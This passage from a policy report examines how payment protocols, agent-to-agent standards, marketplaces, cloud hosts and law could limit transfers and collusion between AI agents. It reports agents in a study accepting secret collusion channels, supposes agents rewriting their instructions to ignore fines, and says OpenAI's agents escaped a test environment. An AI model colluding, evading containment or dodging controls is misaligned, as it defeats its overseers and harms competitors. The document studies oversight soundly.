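| Marketplace | Payments through its checkout | Compute sold there | Log-ins to its own accounts | Bids and messages on its site |
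| Payment network | Payments on its network | Only the payment for it | None | None |
| Cloud provider | Only its own bills | Use of its chips | Keys to its own accounts | Very little |
| State | Through orders to banks and payment firms | Through orders to cloud providers | Through orders to the issuer | Mostly afterwards, through searches and demands for records |

### Inside one company

A developer can train a model to refuse certain transfers, and a company can forbid them in its agents' instructions. Both methods cover all four resources in principle, because the agent handles whatever it sends. But most of the models that Zeng and Rudzicz tested accepted a secret channel, and a written ban made little difference on average in the simulated market with fines. AP2, Google's protocol for payments by agents, does not rely on the agent's good behaviour. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*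 treats the agent as "a potential attacker" and requires conventional software, not a language model, to carry out every check.

A company has firmer control over the tools its agents use. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity software for agents, describes a system in which administrators write a rule for each tool that allows it, denies it or requires approval. If a company required approval for a tool called "send payment", the system would hold the payment, notify a person of who wanted to use the tool and on whom, and wait for an answer. The software checks the rule each time an agent tries to use the tool, so a new limit can take effect on the next attempt.

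This works well for money, compute and credentials, because a company can give its agents a separate tool for each. It works much less well for messages to outside agents. Under A2A, a widely used standard for requests between agents, a message contains free text and has no field that names the requested operation. A permission system can therefore block all messages to an outside agent, but it can't easily distinguish a request for timber prices from a proposal to fix prices.

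AGNTCY suggests adding a field in which the sender declares what it wants done. Since the sender could lie, the declaration could only narrow the sender's permissions, and the receiving agent would still have to check the work against its own rules. This would help against an agent that oversteps its authority but would do little against two agents that have agreed to mislabel their messages.

### What A2A records

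A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026. Each agent has a public "card" that lists its address, its skills and how to log in. The owner can sign the card cryptographically so that others can check that nobody has altered it. But *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) points out that the signature doesn't show that the owner is trustworthy. There is also no standard registry for looking up agents.

The standard also has a procedure for asking permission. In AGNTCY's example, an engineer asks an agent to find out why an online checkout has become slow and fix it if that is safe. The agent hands the job to a specialist agent, which finds that it needs to restart the payment system but lacks the authority. The specialist pauses and asks for authorisation. The first agent also pauses and passes the request to the engineer, who can judge the restart against the original goal.

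However, A2A doesn't define what the engineer's approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. Each company, or whoever issues the permission, has to set those terms separately. A2A doesn't handle payments either, so a spending limit has to come from another protocol.

It does give some protection against the spread of credentials. If the engineer sent a password back down the chain, both agents could read it. Ghumare explains that credentials should instead go through a separate channel controlled by the agent that asked for them. To limit credential transfers, a supervisor could start by enforcing that practice.

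### What payment protocols record

AP2 records permission in "mandates", which are digitally signed statements. A checkout mandate describes the purchase and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate authorises the payment and goes to the companies that process it.

If the user is present, they see the final order and sign it. Otherwise, the user first signs "open" mandates that limit what the agent may buy and how much it may spend. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it fills in the details and signs "closed" mandates with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies then check the purchase against the user's limits.

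Suppose the furniture retailer's agent pays the data firm once a day. Using the options in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the retailer could set these limits:

- The agent may pay only the data firm.
- Each payment may be at most $100.
- The agent may pay once a day, up to 30 times.
- The total may not exceed $2,500.
- All payments must take place in April.

If the agent has spent $2,450 and tries to pay another $100, the payment fails because the total of $2,550 would exceed the limit. This works only if someone keeps a running total. The format's documentation is also inconsistent, because it defines the largest payment in whole cents but gives 100.50 as an example. If one company reads a limit as cents and another reads it as dollars, the second could allow a hundred times as much as the first.

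Mastercard developed a similar scheme with Google and published it in March 2026. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), which is still a draft, describes a chain of three signatures for purchases that an agent makes alone. The card provider gives the user a signed credential that lasts about a year. The user signs limits for the agent, which last between 24 hours and 30 days. The agent signs the final purchase, and that signature expires after about five minutes.

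One of Mastercard's examples is a request for a tennis racket and balls under $300 from a particular shop. Software can enforce the price limit and the shop, but the product's brand, colour and size serve only as information. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, writes for Mastercard that everyone involved can use the record to resolve a dispute, but the draft doesn't cover how.

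Visa's scheme focuses on identifying agents. Visa vets them and gives each approved one its own signing key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. Under Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications*, a merchant uses the matching public key to check that a request is authentic and unaltered. Such keys could help a marketplace recognise the agents whose transfers it wants to limit. But an owner with ten approved agents would have ten keys, so the marketplace would still need to know who owned each agent.

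### Why these limits don't stop collusion

AP2 and Verifiable Intent protect a principal from its own agent, but they don't stop the principal from harming others. A contractor that wanted to pay a rival $50,000 to bid high could sign a mandate for that amount with the rival as payee, and the payment would pass every check.

To enforce a limit that principals didn't choose, a payment company would have to add its own rule and apply it to each customer's total. AP2's budget covers only one mandate, so a user who signs ten mandates for $1,000 each has authorised $10,000. A card network could add up these amounts for its own cards, but it wouldn't see payments on other networks.

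The protocols' privacy rules also make disguised payments harder to spot. The payment companies receive the amount and the payee, while the merchant receives the list of goods. If one bidder's agent paid another $50 for worthless restaurant tips, the payment companies would see an ordinary $50 purchase. Only the buyer and the rival that sold the tips would have the details.

Each payment mandate contains a code derived from the order, so an investigator with access to both the order and payment records could match them and learn what the agent supposedly bought, who authorised it and within what limits. AP2 and Verifiable Intent would therefore help an authority prove that a forbidden payment was made more than they would help a network prevent one. A colluding principal could avoid leaving this evidence by paying some other way.

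The record is also incomplete when agents delegate, because AP2 does not currently cover one shopping agent delegating to another. A draft published through the IETF (2026), which develops internet standards, describes how one agent could authorise another to make payments for it under a spending cap. The draft concerns x402, the stablecoin payment method from the timber example, but it is a proposal and companies do not have to use it.

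Payments are one of the better places to apply a limit. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, argues that financial activity is easy to measure and passes through a few companies that can observe and block it. The argument weakens as agents move from cards and bank accounts to wallets they control themselves.

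### Marketplaces and cloud providers

A marketplace operator can see the bids, keep messages on its own system and require everyone to pay through its checkout. If it verifies who owns each agent, it can also add up transfers by owner. But if two bidders' agents deal with each other on another site, the operator sees only the resulting bids.

Platforms already block agents, and Boulos (2025) argues in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* that they do so arbitrarily, threatening liberty as well as consumer choice. A marketplace that sells its own goods could use a transfer limit as an excuse to shut out agents that send shoppers elsewhere. Published rules and a right of appeal would reduce this risk, though secret triggers for circuit breakers would be hard to reconcile with either.

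Cloud providers can meter computing power and cut off a customer. But if one agent rents chips and uses them to run another agent's job, the meter shows only the first agent's normal use. The provider would have to inspect the work to discover the transfer, and many customers pay for privacy.

A company that hosts a language model can see more of what an agent does than one that only rents out chips, because the agent has to send text to the model at every step. The host can also withdraw access to the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its most powerful models. The order relied on export control law and did not concern transfers between agents, but it shows that a government can affect many agents at once through the company that hosts their model.

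### What governments have asked for

China has put the most explicit duties on payment companies. A payment company there could tie each transfer to an owner by combining the identity checks in the Chinese payment association's August convention with the national digital identity cards for agents. The convention covers only payments, not the passwords or price plans that agents send each other.

The United States had no federal rules on agents' payments as of late August, and American companies have been building identity and authorisation systems before the law has settled who pays when something goes wrong. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes its records as evidence that can help payment networks work out liability, not as a rule that assigns it. Mastercard's draft does not claim to comply with European payment law.

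A liability rule could do more than a technical standard to make companies enforce a transfer limit. A bank that had to compensate customers for every payment above their limit would have a reason to check the limit carefully. Collusion would need a different rule, because a customer who authorised a side payment has no loss to claim.

### Agents with nobody behind them

All of this assumes that someone can find the agent's principal. In August 2026, the economist Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson considered what the law could do about untethered agents, whose principals nobody can trace or hold responsible. An owner might release an agent deliberately, die, or live in a country such as North Korea that foreign courts can't reach. An agent might belong to a shell company with no money, or be the last in a long chain of agents, each started by the one before.

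Since an agent with no owner can't be regulated directly, Cowen and Pearson would regulate those who deal with it. An agent would have to register before a cloud provider could rent it computing power or a bank could open it an account. Anyone who traded with an unregistered agent might become liable for what it did. Cowen and Pearson borrow a comparison from the researcher Shruti Rajagopalan to a ship without a flag, which is presumed unlawful and can be turned away by a port.

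An unregistered agent could still earn cryptocurrency, or even trade in a currency that agents had created. But it would eventually have to deal with the people who sell the chips and electricity it needs. Cowen and Pearson expect most agents to find operating outside the system too expensive.

*How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, proposes a registration design in which an authority would issue a digital certificate for an "algorithmic corporation". Whoever held the matching secret key could act as that corporation. The law could then attach assets and debts to the certificate without deciding how many agents were acting as the corporation. But the design requires a human owner on record, which an untethered agent doesn't have.

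Cowen and Pearson also ask whether registered agents should hold assets that a court could seize. The threat of seizure works only if the agent has enough to lose. Suppose an illegal shortcut would earn an agent $3,000 and carries a 20 per cent chance of a million-dollar fine. If the agent has only $10,000, it would lose $2,000 on average, so the shortcut still pays. The fine would deter the agent only if it had more than $15,000 to lose.

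This proposal conflicts with the aims of a transfer ban. A regulator who fears accumulation wants agents to own little, but seizure deters only agents with substantial assets they want to keep. The ban would also make it harder to raise the money to register. An agent that needed $15,000 couldn't borrow it from other agents, so it would have to earn the money first or find a human lender. A locked deposit would ease the conflict, since the agent could lose the money but couldn't use it to gain power. Cowen and Pearson acknowledge that such a deposit is expensive, because the money can't be used productively while it is locked.

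Insurance could replace part of the deposit. The insurer could charge risky agents more, but only if agents couldn't escape a bad record by taking a new identity.

### Why seizure might not work

Cowen and Pearson call their essay an exploratory test and raise serious objections to it. The most basic is that an agent has no clear boundary. It is a program that repeatedly calls a language model, but one program can call several models, and many programs can share a model. A court might seize the assets attached to one certificate while the system that made the decision kept running under another. An agent could also publish its secret key, and its signature would then no longer show who had acted.

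An agent could also pay someone with no savings to open a bank account for it. Its victims could then sue only that person, who would have no money to compensate them. Raising the capital required for every account would exclude poor people as well as agents. Cowen and Pearson expect the same difficulty with any law that treats agents and people differently, because each can act for the other.

Fines might change agents' motives for the worse. An agent that learned to care about money could treat a fine as the price of breaking a rule, and the greediest agents might end up with the most money. An agent might also rewrite its own instructions to ignore fines if it realised that people were using money to control it.

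Cowen and Pearson concede that registration would mainly catch agents that were "mostly law-abiding to begin with", because some agents could operate outside the system.

Broughel, in *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, replies that all financial regulation has this limit, and is more worried about how governments choose their targets. In 2013, the US Justice Department began pressing banks to drop payday lenders, gun dealers and other lawful businesses. It ended the effort in 2017 after acknowledging the harm to legitimate firms. Broughel thinks it is fair to act against offenders through their banks, but only if a public law defines the offence. He also accepts that such policies would mostly fail to reach fully untethered agents if these became common.

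His reply is more convincing for collusion than for accumulation. A construction company that rigs bids has an address, a bank account and a reason to stay in business, so even a rule that catches only those who depend on lawful services can catch it. An agent that gathers computing power for a purpose no person approved has much more reason to avoid those services.

### Where a limit would hold today

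A single operator can enforce limits most easily because it can refuse to give an agent a payment tool, issue each password for one purpose and record every message on its own systems. These limits still depend on keeping the agents contained. OpenAI's agents, for example, escaped their test environment and reached Hugging Face.

Identifying agents takes much more work between companies. According to AGNTCY, an agent often has to register separately with each partner's log-in system, so a company with 20 agents and 30 partners would need up to 600 registrations. Engineers are drafting a standard that would instead let an agent use a web address as its identity and publish its public keys there. Until such methods spread, it is more practical to enforce limits in a marketplace with its own accounts than on the open internet.

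A marketplace could already block payments between bidders in the same auction, restrict their messages to its own channels and count transfers by verified owner. Its rules would cover only what happened on its site. It could ask bidders to declare side payments made elsewhere, and it could report suspicious cases to the competition authority, as a human auctioneer would.

Agents that run open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the hardest to control. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, spread rapidly after its release in November 2025, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Its users can connect it to any model. A company that hosts a model can cut off their access, but no company can do so if they download a model and run it themselves.

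Suppose two such agents run in different countries, exchange encrypted messages and pay each other in cryptocurrency from their own wallets. No marketplace, bank or cloud provider handles these transfers, and neither country's government can order the other's residents to stop them. Even if a public ledger shows the payments, it may not show who owns the wallets. A regulator could reach these agents only when they tried to rent chips, open an account or buy something, and only if the company they dealt with checked who they were.
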